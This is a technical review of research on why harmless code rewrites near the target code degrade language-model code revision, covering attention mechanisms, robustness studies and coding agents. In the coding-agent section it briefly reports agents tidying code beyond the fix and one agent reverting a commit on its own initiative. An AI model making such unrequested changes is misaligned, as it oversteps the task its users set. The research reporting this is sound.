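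Changing only the cue lowered the share of correct answers by 20 to 44 percentage points. Strictly speaking, this change preserves semantics, but it is a much harsher test than `qwert` because the new cue is misleading. Abdelsalam and colleagues also kept only functions where the conflict misled at least one of the models.

To find where the change took effect, they copied the residual stream at one token and one layer from one version's run into the other's. A recovery score of 1 means the copy made the model's preference between the two answers fully match that of the run it came from.

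| Where they copied the vector | Layer with the highest recovery (median) | Highest recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed tokens | About 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token, where the answer begins | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The scores near 1 are expected, because the changed tokens are the only difference between the two runs at the start of the network, and the last token alone determines the answer at the end. The main finding, in the middle row, is that the change passed through a few intermediate tokens, typically just one per run, rather than spreading evenly over the text. In one example, the 0 in a test for even numbers carried much of the effect of changing "even" to "odd".

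The score of 0.52 is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted only intermediate tokens that scored at least 0.3. The experiment also didn't separate the value pathway from the score pathway or vary the distance between the change and the code the task depends on. It shows that information from a small change can collect at a few other tokens in the middle layers, but not that those tokens have to be nearby.

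### Finding the right code and copying it

In the example, the model also has to connect the comment to line 3 and copy most of the method. Induction heads do this kind of copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. An earlier head writes information about the previous token into each position. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to the position that followed its previous occurrence and copies the token there.

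When the model has just written `long` in its answer, an induction head can attend to the first piece of `qwert` in the prompt, because the vector there records that `long` came before it. Renaming the variable changes what the head copies through the value pathway. It also changes the key of the next token, `=`, which now records that it follows a piece of `qwert`, and this can affect a later match through the score pathway. Induction heads match text, so they can copy from any distance, like the retrieval heads described earlier.

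*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that a token after a two-token match gets more than twice as much attention as one after a single-token match, and a token after a three-token match gets even more. Attention to distant text also depends on the exact word, so a question about "the pet" does not direct attention to a passage about "the cat". If someone renamed `profile` in the method but not in the comment, the model could lose the link between them. The code-revision study renamed both, so a mismatched name can't explain its results.

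Feucht and colleagues found a second set of heads that attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning rather than its exact tokens. They disabled each set in turn by replacing its outputs with their averages. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the token-copying heads ruined the copying of nonsense but not of ordinary English words. Without the meaning-copying heads, the model got worse at translating and giving synonyms but not at copying word for word.

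With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent list comprehension. This closely resembles the behavior of the code-revision tools that made the right fix but undid the rewrite. Perhaps those tools also copied the meaning of a line when they should have copied its exact form. Nobody has tested whether the same heads are responsible.

On this account, the model can copy `start` either way, but copying a nonsense name like `qwert` depends on the token-copying heads. Those heads must usually copy such names correctly, because random names were among the less harmful rewrites in code revision.

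A token also becomes more likely in the output just because it appears in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found this consistently, even when the added text was unrelated to the question. In most of the models tested, irrelevant text also slightly lowered the score of the correct answer. Adding a name to the prompt can therefore make the model more likely to output that name where a different token is correct.

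The heads that carry out these steps in code revision are unknown. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a different task, where a model labels a sentence after seeing labelled examples. Heads in early layers attend to the new sentence, heads in later layers attend to the examples, and heads in layers 20–29 attend to the matching labels.

### One altered token leads to another

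Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose it writes the more familiar `long start` instead of `long qwert`. At line 4, it can then copy `qwert` from the prompt or `start` from its own answer. Copying `start` produces a program that works but fails exact match, while copying `qwert` produces one that won't compile.

Small losses in reliability also add up over a long answer. The rewritten methods in the code-revision study average 59 tokens. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, given that all the earlier ones are right, it gets all 59 right in 94% of attempts. At 99.5% per token, this falls to 74%.

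Abdelsalam and colleagues found direct evidence that a change can affect the output through text the model has already generated. They asked the same models to write unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Part of the effect of the changed cue or code passed through one or two tokens the model had already written in the test, and this effect peaked around layers 11 to 13. Copying the vector at the most effective of these tokens recovered about half of the difference.

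Because the model writes out the whole method, it has just copied line 2 when it starts on the null check. Line 2 is next to the referenced region in the prompt, and its copy is now also next to the token being produced. If the model simply attends more to recent tokens, an odd name on line 2 could disturb the fix, even if the model gives no extra weight to text around the region. This would apply to all five code-revision tools, including T5-small, because its decoder also attends to what it has already written. It is a plausible cause of the proximity effect, but the study didn't test it.

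### What the causal mask rules out

A decoder's causal mask prevents renaming `start` on line 4 from changing any vectors on line 3. If only mixing around the referenced region made the output worse, rewriting the text after it would do no harm.

Vasson and colleagues observed this limit with classifiers. In an assignment, the variable's name comes before the expression that determines its role. They edited code so that a variable lost its role, then tested whether the classifiers ranked the original above the edited version. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The classifiers succeeded 50% to 59% of the time when they read from the variable's name, and 79% to 92% when they read from the end of the statement. The model still had the information, but only at later positions.

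The position results from code revision only partly fit mixing. Rewrites entirely after the reviewed code did slightly more harm than those entirely before it, which doesn't fit. But among rewrites that partly overlapped the code, those that extended before it did more harm than those that extended after it, as mixing would predict. Some kinds of rewrite may also be more common in one position than another.

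Exact match makes the comparison even harder, because a model can write a perfect null check and then fail by miscopying line 4. Interference from recently written text has the same limitation as mixing, because the model writes the fix before it gets to line 4. Under either explanation, later rewrites should rarely spoil the fix itself, though they could still spoil the rest of the answer. Comparing edit match for the same rewrite before and after the reviewed code, in decoders only, would be a much better test.

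Later code can still affect the output despite the mask. When the model writes its answer, it can attend to line 4 as easily as to line 2, so rewriting line 4 can change the output, either because the model copies from it or because it draws attention away from other lines.

### Other explanations of the proximity effect

The table lists four possible reasons why nearby rewrites do more harm, including local attention, and gives a result that each should produce.

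| Explanation | Why nearness would matter | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Local attention | Nearby changes alter the vectors at the region or the text written just before the fix | The same rewrite does less harm when unrelated lines separate it from the region |
| Relevance to the task | Nearby code is more often part of the fix or connected to it | Distance stops mattering among equally relevant rewrites |
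| Copying | The model is more likely to miscopy or tidy code close to its edit | Nearness lowers exact match but not edit match |
| Familiar patterns | A nearby rewrite breaks up a sequence that the model knows from training | Unusual rewrites do more harm than common ones at the same distance |

The most obvious alternative explanation is relevance, which the code-revision regression doesn't account for. Renaming `start` is a good test because the null check doesn't depend on it. Renaming `profile` on line 1 would be a poor test because the name also appears in line 3, the comment and the fix.

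Copying errors explain many of the failures, since the tools did much worse on exact match than on edit match. Pirouzkhah and colleagues also measured how many extra tokens a tool changed when it made all the required edits. On methods with a dead assignment, the LoRA-tuned LLaMA changed 73% more tokens than the reference revision did, compared with 2% more for LLaMA 3.3-70B.

Copying alone, though, predicts errors anywhere in the method, so it doesn't explain why they would occur near the edit in particular. The edit might interrupt the match, because once the model has inserted `return false;`, the text it has just written no longer lines up with line 2 of the prompt. The last token, `;`, matches several places in the method, which gives an induction head less information for locating the start of line 3. Odd code at that point might make a mistake more likely. This follows from how induction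 heads work, but it is a conjecture about code revision.

The evidence for familiar patterns comes mainly from variable names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) finds that misleading names disrupt models' understanding of code, and attributes this to the names' meaning, since the program's structure stays the same. The code-revision results fit this explanation. Shuffling the existing names harmed four of the five tools more than replacing them with random letters did, on both exact match and edit match, even though the shuffled names are ordinary words. The comparison is imperfect because shuffling needs at least two variables, which excludes some methods.

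That result suggests that a name with the wrong meaning can be worse than one with an unfamiliar spelling. It doesn't show whether distance matters, because both rewrites change names throughout the method. Familiar patterns would make nearby changes matter more only if the model had learned the fix together with the lines around it, for example that a null check usually follows a certain kind of statement. That would also be a preference for local context, but it would come from the training data and could operate through any of the pathways above.

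## Is the effect found in other tasks and in newer models?

Language models also tend to use text near the answer better than distant text in question answering and in learning from examples. These results resemble the proximity effect, but most come from moving useful information, whereas the proximity effect concerns harmless rewrites. Harmless rewrites still cause newer coding agents to fail, but three 2026 tests of these agents don't compare rewrites near the relevant code with rewrites further away.

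### Moving the question through the prompt

When the question comes last, text near the question is also near the end of the prompt, so an experiment can't separate the two effects. Masked diffusion language models avoid this problem. They fill in mask tokens that stand for missing text and attend in both directions, so the answer can be anywhere in the prompt.

In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) tested two families of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Each prompt taught a rule through ten examples, placed together in a block among 40 distracting examples that followed a rule about numbers. If the rule was to pick the adjective, for instance, an example listed "knit", "quirky" and "persuade" and gave "quirky" as the answer. They paired eight word rules with two number rules and tested each of the 16 combinations on 1,000 questions.

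When the question was at the end of the prompt, accuracy was highest with the relevant block directly before it, and fell steadily as the block moved towards the start. Recency bias alone could explain this result, so the researchers also put the question at the start and in the middle. Accuracy was again highest when the relevant examples were close to the question. Recency bias would predict the opposite when the question comes first, because the examples next to it are then about as far from the end of the prompt as they can be.

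The experiment separates nearness to the target from nearness to the end of the prompt. But its target, the masked answer, is both where the model writes and the part of the input the task refers to, whereas in code revision these are in different places. So we can't tell from this experiment whether the models favour text near where they write or text near the part the task refers to.

It also measures how well the models use helpful examples at different distances. A model that relies more on nearby examples may also be more easily disturbed by a harmless change to them, but the researchers didn't make such changes.

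Position still mattered in other ways. Accuracy was lowest overall when the question came first, and Dream generally did better with the relevant examples to the left of the question. Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, which generates text from left to right, and Dream may have kept some of that model's tendencies.

In a second task, each example was a point with three whole-number coordinates and a label, and the model had to label a new point. The examples most similar to the new point are usually the most informative. Accuracy dropped when those examples were far from the masked question in the prompt, whether the question was at the start or the end. The drop was larger in left-to-right models than in the diffusion models.

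LLaDA-MoE-Base is an exception. Its accuracy hardly depended on where the relevant examples were, although it was also much lower overall. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that position may have mattered less because the model was trained on longer texts, of up to 8,000 tokens. But this doesn't explain why the instruction-tuned version had a strong bias toward nearby examples.

### Where gradients and accuracy disagree

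Piskorz and colleagues also measured gradient influence, using prompts that randomly mixed relevant and distracting examples. With the question at the end, influence was high at both ends of the prompt and lower in the middle. But the diffusion models' accuracy had been lowest when the relevant examples were at the start. From the gradients alone, we would have expected examples to be more useful at the start than in the middle.

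The two measures capture different things. Gradient influence doesn't show whether a token helps or harms the answer, and it also counts the distracting examples, so text at the start could affect the model's output without making it more accurate. The researchers also rescaled each model's gradients to run from 0 to 1, which makes even a shallow curve look deep.

When the question was in the middle or at the start, the gradients followed the same pattern as accuracy and were highest near the question. In LLaDA-MoE-Base the two patterns differed again, this time because the gradients varied with position while accuracy barely did.

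Another of their experiments shows that closeness alone doesn't determine how much text disturbs the output. The researchers added extra mask tokens after the masked answer and ignored the model's predictions for them. These tokens contain no information about the task, but they lowered accuracy by up to 23 percentage points in the base LLaDA model and 27 in the instruction-tuned one. Rows of dots in the same place lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points. The distance was the same, so the difference must come from how the models treat mask tokens.

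The researchers reduced the problem by further training LLaDA to make the same prediction however many masks followed the answer. This also weakened its preference for nearby examples, so at least part of that preference comes from training and isn't fixed by the architecture.

### Answers far from the question's words

An older study, *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022), examined ordinary question answering, where the model has to pick the answer out of a passage. It measured how far each answer was from the nearest word that also appeared in the question. For example, a question asks how often the magazine *The Juggler* is published, and the passage says it "is released twice a year". The answer, "twice", comes two words after "is", which is also in the question.

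BERT was trained on SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then on parts of it in which the nearest shared word was always on one side of the answer or inside it. The table gives the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The columns group the test questions by where the nearest shared word was relative to the answer.

| Training examples | 3 or more words before | Just before | Inside the answer | Just after | 3 or more words after |
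|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.2 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 92.5 | 81.4 |
| Shared word before the answer | 78.2 | 88.4 | 67.8 | 71.6 | 69.5 |
| Shared word inside the answer | 60.8 | 73.1 | 82.9 | 67.7 | 52.9 |
| Shared word after the answer | 68.0 | 74.1 | 63.2 | 90.3 | 75.4 |

With the full training set, the score was about eight points lower when the answer was three or more words from the nearest word shared with the question than when it was one or two words away. This is an effect of distance, over a few words, from the text the question points to. But answers far from any shared word may also be harder to find for other reasons, such as heavier paraphrasing.

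The other rows suggest that the model learned much of this pattern from its training examples. When the shared word had always come before the answer in training, the model scored 88.4 if the word came just before the answer and 71.6 if it came just after. The word is next to the answer in both cases, so a general preference for nearby text can't explain the gap. Short distances are also the most common in SQuAD, and Shinoda and colleagues found that the model did better at distances it had seen more often.

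### When the model has to find the code itself

In the code-revision study, the tools received tags marking the code the reviewer meant. In *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had to work out which code to change from an instruction. They trained a diffusion model, DiffuCoder, to fill in chosen regions of a Python file while the rest of the file stayed locked. Of their 210 test instructions, 142 required changes in more than one place.

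Given the correct regions, the model solved 25.4% of these 142 tasks. When another model predicted the regions, the system solved 10.6%. This comparison understates what the filling model could do with predicted regions, because only 53 of the tasks reached it. For the others, the system kept the output of an ordinary search-and-replace method, which solved 11.3% on its own.

The predicted regions were often incomplete. They touched every place that needed a change in only 31 of the 142 tasks. To find out which errors mattered, the researchers started from the correct regions and introduced one kind of error at a time:

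| Regions the model could change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The correct regions | 25.4% |
| One correct region missing | 6.3% |
| Every region one line wider on each side | 7.7% |
| One unnecessary region added | 20.4% |
| Two unnecessary regions added | 8.5% |

The drop to 6.3% is unsurprising, because a missing region makes the required change impossible. The drop from widening is more relevant to the proximity effect. The model could still see the original lines and only had to copy them next to its edit, yet it solved less than a third as many tasks. This fits the idea that models miscopy code close to the part they are changing.

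It is unclear whether closeness to the edit made those lines hard to copy. A single unnecessary region, which could be anywhere in the file, did much less harm, but it also gave the model less code to rewrite. Widening usually added at least four lines, because every task had two or more regions. A fair comparison would open the same number of lines next to the edit and far from it.

Another test in the same study comes closer to separating the writing position from the referenced region. The model had to fill one gap in a program, writing the missing code either in place or at the end of the prompt. With equivalent training for both layouts, it solved 61.9% of the multi-line gaps in place and 55.2% at the end. For single-line gaps, the results were almost equal, at 94.6% and 94.3%. Writing close to the surrounding code therefore seems to help with longer gaps. The test didn't include harmless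 rewrites, so we don't know whether writing in place also makes the model more sensitive to them.

### Harmless changes in other tasks

Several other studies show that models' behaviour depends on the surface form of their input, but they don't test distance from the text a task refers to. In an early study of code completion, *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024), Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues altered the first part of a program and asked ten models to write the rest. They ran unit tests on the result, so any working code could pass, even if it didn't exactly match a reference answer.

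On programming contest problems, swapping the two branches of an if–else statement changed the models' success by an average of 26 to 33 percentage points, counting changes in either direction. Swapping two independent statements changed it by 5 to 13 points. The if–else swap was always right before where the model started writing, while the swapped statements could be anywhere in the first three quarters of the program.

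The two changes differ in kind as well as in distance, so distance may not fully explain that result. After an if–else swap, the model has to write a different branch first. The choice of operator also mattered, at least in StarCoder, one of the ten models. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered its success by 16.9 points, while replacing `<=` with `>` lowered it by only 1.5. Both replacements occur in the same position, but `>` was nearly four times as common in the training data. This supports the explanation that rewrites lower success by breaking up familiar patterns.

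Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, tested how well ten models find bugs, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They put a bug into each of 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked the models for the number of the faulty line. When a model found the bug, they made harmless changes to the program and asked again. Across about 750,000 tasks, the models missed 78% of the bugs they had found before.

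Some of this loss may be due to chance. The models often found fewer than a third of the bugs in the original programs, so they probably found some of those by luck. As in the code-revision study, running the models again on the unchanged programs would show how many.

The position of the bug also mattered. Of the bugs the models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. In Haroon and colleagues' example prompt, the program comes after the question, so its first lines are the furthest from the answer. The pattern is therefore the opposite of recency bias. One possible reason is that a model has to count lines to give a line number, and may miscount further down.

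The researchers also varied where in the program they made the harmless changes. Their data could therefore show whether a change does more harm close to the bug, but they report only the effect of the bug's own position.

The problem also occurs outside code. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B rows of numbers and asked them to predict a value for a new row. Renaming the variables, for example from "X0" to "First_Variable", changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by as much as 82%. Reordering the variables changed it by at most about 12%.

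They repeated the predictions without changing anything and found that chance could not explain most of these differences. But the new names appeared in every row of the prompt, so the experiment did not test the effect of distance.

Reversing the order of the rows is a closer test of the effect, because it changes which row is next to the question. With ten rows, this raised GPT-4o-mini's error by 69% in one setting, but with 500 rows the increase was 2%. Liu and colleagues found that the first and last rows received the most attention in Llama-3-8B, and they offer this as a partial explanation. However, the largest effects were in GPT-4o-mini, whose attention weights aren't public, and reversing the rows changed Llama's error by less than 10%.

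### Coding agents

Newer systems often work as coding agents, which search a project, open and edit files, and run tests over many steps. Their instructions usually describe a problem without pointing to particular lines. The nearest equivalent of the referenced region is the code that the correct fix changes, which the agent has to find.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. They edited the projects in four ways that don't affect what the code does. The table shows the change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points.

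| Change | Where | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded problem description | Instructions | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| New names for files, functions and classes | Whole project | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordered functions and classes | Files that the fix changes | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code | Code that the fix changes | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

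Rewriting the code at the fix did much less harm than renaming things across the whole project. We would expect the reverse if nearness to the fix were the main influence. This is the clearest evidence against a general proximity effect, but it isn't a direct test, because the new names also appeared in the code at the fix and renaming affected far more code than the local rewrite.

Renaming also makes the code harder to find. With all four changes, more than 80% of the agents' additional actions were spent exploring the project. In one case, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and arrived at the same fix. A distant name can matter to an agent because it helps the agent find the right file. In the code-revision study, the tags made this search unnecessary.

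Chen and colleagues believe that the agents had partly memorised these well-known projects. In support of this, GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 newer problems (17.27%) both with and without the changes. But with so few problems solved, the test could easily have missed a drop of a few points.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, accounted for chance more carefully. They combined two agent programs with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. For each of 54 problems, they ran every combination 20 times on the original version and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. This let them separate the effect of the rewrites from the ordinary variation between runs.

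The effects were small. The share of problems solved fell in 13 of the 16 configurations tested, each a combination of a model, an agent program and a benchmark. The largest drop was 6.7 points, and three problems accounted for about two thirds of it. Only six of the drops were statistically significant.

Some of the failures resemble those in code revision. Agents occasionally tidied the rewritten code while making their fix, which made the edit larger and riskier. One agent noticed that the latest commit had added the strange code and reversed that commit. Others had trouble finding the right place, for instance when a search for a word from the problem description led them to unused code that the researchers had planted.

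*SWE-Shift* (2026) tested the most recent models. It covered 17 agent systems, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and changed the project while the agent was working. Agents that succeeded when the project stayed the same often failed when it changed. But these changes were relevant to the task, so agents were supposed to respond to them. The results therefore show how well agents adapt, not whether they ignore harmless differences.

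None of these three studies varies the distance between a harmless change and the code that needs fixing. Researchers could do this with a tool built by Mahmud and colleagues, which includes a small programming language for specifying which files to rewrite and how much of each. They could rewrite only the files that the fix changes, or only the others. In their own experiments, Mahmud and colleagues always rewrote the files that the fix changes, along with a random selection of other files.

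Even with equal amounts of rewriting, rewriting distant files might do less harm simply because an agent reads only the files it opens and may never open the distant ones. To test for a proximity effect inside the model, researchers would have to make sure it had read both the near and the distant code.

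## Do attention weights show which input changes would alter the output?

The local-attention explanation assumes that changing a token with a large attention weight would alter the output more than changing one with a small weight. Experiments support this only loosely. Attention weights averaged over all heads predict the effect of deleting text well for some models and badly for others, although a learned combination of heads can predict it about as well as estimates from dozens of trial deletions. Most of these tests delete text or directly change the weights, and a harmless rewrite may have quite different effects.

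### The 2019 dispute

The debate began with an older design, the bidirectional LSTM with attention. The LSTM processes a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a decision, such as whether a film review is positive. Because this design has only one set of attention weights, researchers often drew them as a heat map over the words and treated the map as an explanation of the decision.

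In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: leave-one-out, which is blank-out applied to one word at a time, and gradient influence with the attention weights held fixed, which leaves out the score pathway. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The ranges in the table cover the two classes in each task.

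| Task | Weights and gradients | Weights and leave-one-out | Weights and gradients, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in patient records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings order just over two thirds of word pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. The last column is for a simpler model that doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer. Its weights agree with the gradients much better, so the mixing is probably why the LSTM's weights are unreliable.

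Most words in a long text hardly affect the output, so ranking them by importance is noisy, which lowers tau. But Jain and Wallace point out that gradients and leave-one-out, which are subject to the same noise, agreed much better with each other than with attention on all but one dataset.

They also changed the weights while leaving the word vectors alone. Shuffling the weights at random often barely affected the output, even when one word had most of the weight. They then searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original $\alpha$ that gave nearly the same output:

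$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ and can't exceed 0.69. TVD is half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. The search often found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum. For one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the new ones favoured "was", but the model gave the review a 1% probability of being positive with either set.

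For example, suppose the LSTM gives three words the values −2.0, −1.9 and −2.1, where a negative number stands for a negative review. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of −2.00, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give −2.07. The average barely changes because the LSTM has already spread the negative sentiment across all three words. By contrast, when patient records mentioned diabetes, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

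### Removing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen weights to zero in similar text classifiers, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the final layer again. In a task that sorts questions into ten topics, setting the highest sentence weight to zero changed the decision in 9.2% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence's weight. The weights were therefore informative, but in 89.6% of cases neither change altered the decision, even though the texts averaged only about six sentences.

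They also removed items one after another until the decision changed. Going from the highest weight to the lowest was usually faster than a random order, but slower than ranking items by the gradient of the decision score $d$ with respect to each weight:

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial a_i} = \nabla_z d \cdot v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector at item $i$ and $z$ is the weighted average. The gradient depends on what the vector contains and how the final layer uses it, and the weight measures neither. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking was faster at least 1.6 times as often as it was slower.

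Without mixing, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better. Decisions also changed after fewer removals when mixing was limited to neighbouring words than when it covered the whole text. Both results fit Jain and Wallace's finding that mixing makes the weights a worse guide to which input changes would alter the output.

### What counts as an explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those by hand, separately for each text, so no trained model had ever produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a whole second model $a$ to copy the predictions of the original model $b$ with different attention, by minimising

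$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the original model's, and the second rewards attention weights that differ from the original's, using another measure of the distance between two sets of weights. On all four tasks, the second models scored as well as the originals with an average JSD of at least 0.4 between their weights, though the second models' weights were less extreme than the hand-set ones.

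Some tasks do not need learned attention weights. In classifying news as world or business, equal weights for every word gave an F1 score of 0.960, against 0.964 for learned weights. Finding other weights that also work means little on such tasks, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both of their news tasks.

They then tested whether the learned weights were useful in a different model. They put the weights into a simple classifier that processes each word separately, and kept them fixed while training it.

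| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on every task, so they pick out informative words. The second model's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks, even though the two models made nearly the same predictions.

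Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that the answer depends on what we want from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, and a faithful one reflects how the model reached its decision. A text can have several plausible explanations, so a second set of weights doesn't refute the first. But they agree that alternative weights are a problem for anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation.

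A faithful explanation of the proximity effect must show whether changing a token would change the output. The most direct evidence in the dispute on whether attention weights show this is their correlation with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a token is removed. Nobody in the dispute contested those correlations.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that a second model trained to repeat the original's predictions, mistakes included, will tend to learn similar attention, so the test may miss alternative weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different weights on question answering and inference tasks. Alternative weights may be easiest to find in simple classification, where the model reduces a whole text to one number.

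### What carries over to language models?

We can learn little about language models from the 2019 figures, because a language model has hundreds of heads or more and tens of thousands of possible output tokens. If a head that copies `profile` attended to `timer` instead, the output would probably change. So I don't expect attention weights to be as interchangeable in code revision as they were in film reviews.

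The problem of mixing carries over to transformers and is probably worse there, because an LSTM classifier mixes information once before its only attention layer, while a transformer mixes it again in every layer.

Attention weights averaged over heads can also miss what determines the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Average attention to the instruction was therefore nearly the same whether or not the model followed it, although attention could still have differed in a few decisive heads.

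### Correcting the weights

The simplest correction takes account of what a head reads. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues replace the weight with the length of the vector that token $j$ actually contributes to position $i$:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

The earlier head gives weights of 0.20 to the current token, 0.17 to the previous token, 0.03 to a word 40 tokens back and 0.60 to the first token, which is the attention sink. If the transformed value vectors $v_j W_O$ have lengths of 1, 1, 4 and 0.05, the contributions are 0.20, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.03. The attention sink then has the smallest contribution despite having the largest weight, and the distant word's share rises from 3% to about 23% of the total. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, where separator tokens received large weights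 but contributed little because their vectors were short.

A length doesn't show direction, though, and two long vectors can cancel out. It also covers only one layer. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), deals with both problems. It writes the vector after a layer's attention part as a sum of one piece per token, $y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j)$ plus a constant, including the residual stream and the layer's normalisation. A token's contribution is how much closer its piece brings us to $y_i$:

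$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

The subscript 1 means that a vector's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If $y_i$ is (3, 1) and the two pieces are (2, 2) and (1, −1), removing the first leaves (1, −1), which is half the size of $y_i$, while removing the second leaves (2, 2), which is the same size as $y_i$. The first token therefore gets the whole contribution, whereas dividing it by the sizes of the pieces would have given the second token a third. ALTI then multiplies these contributions across layers, as attention rollout does.

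*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) extends this to text generation. Each layer's attention adds something to the logit of the next token $w$, and ALTI traces that addition back to the input tokens:

$$r_i(w) = \sum_{l} \sum_{j} \big(T^{(l)}(x_j) \cdot u_w\big)\, M^{(l-1)}_{ji}$$

Here $T^{(l)}(x_j)$ is what attention in layer $l$ carries from position $j$ to the last position, and $u_w$ is the vector that turns the residual stream into the logit of $w$. $M^{(l-1)}_{ji}$ is the share of position $j$'s representation that comes from input token $i$ after layer $l-1$. On test sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter, this method identified that word more reliably than gradients or blank-out did.

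Neither correction predicts the full effect of changing an input, because both treat the attention weights as fixed and so leave out the score pathway. In the ALTI example, the second token contributes nothing, but replacing it would still alter $y_i$.

Gradients include both pathways, for very small changes. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, in *Telling BERT's Full Story* (2021), applied them to the output $z_i^{(l,h)}$ of each head $h$ in each layer $l$:

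$$g_{ij}^{(l,h)} = \frac{\lVert \partial z_i^{(l,h)} / \partial x_j \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial z_i^{(l,h)} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

Derivatives taken with respect to the input embeddings $x_j$ showed a significant gap between a head's attention weights and the input tokens its output depended on. The gap was traced to mixing in earlier layers, though some patterns persisted through all the layers. So the output of a deep head that attends only to its neighbours may still depend on distant parts of the original text.

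### Predicting the effect of deletions

Heads differ so much that averaging them may be the main mistake. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own coefficient. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text $s$ as

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$, they took 2,000 examples and hid a random half of the text from the model 32 times in each. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted how these deletions changed the probability of the original answer.

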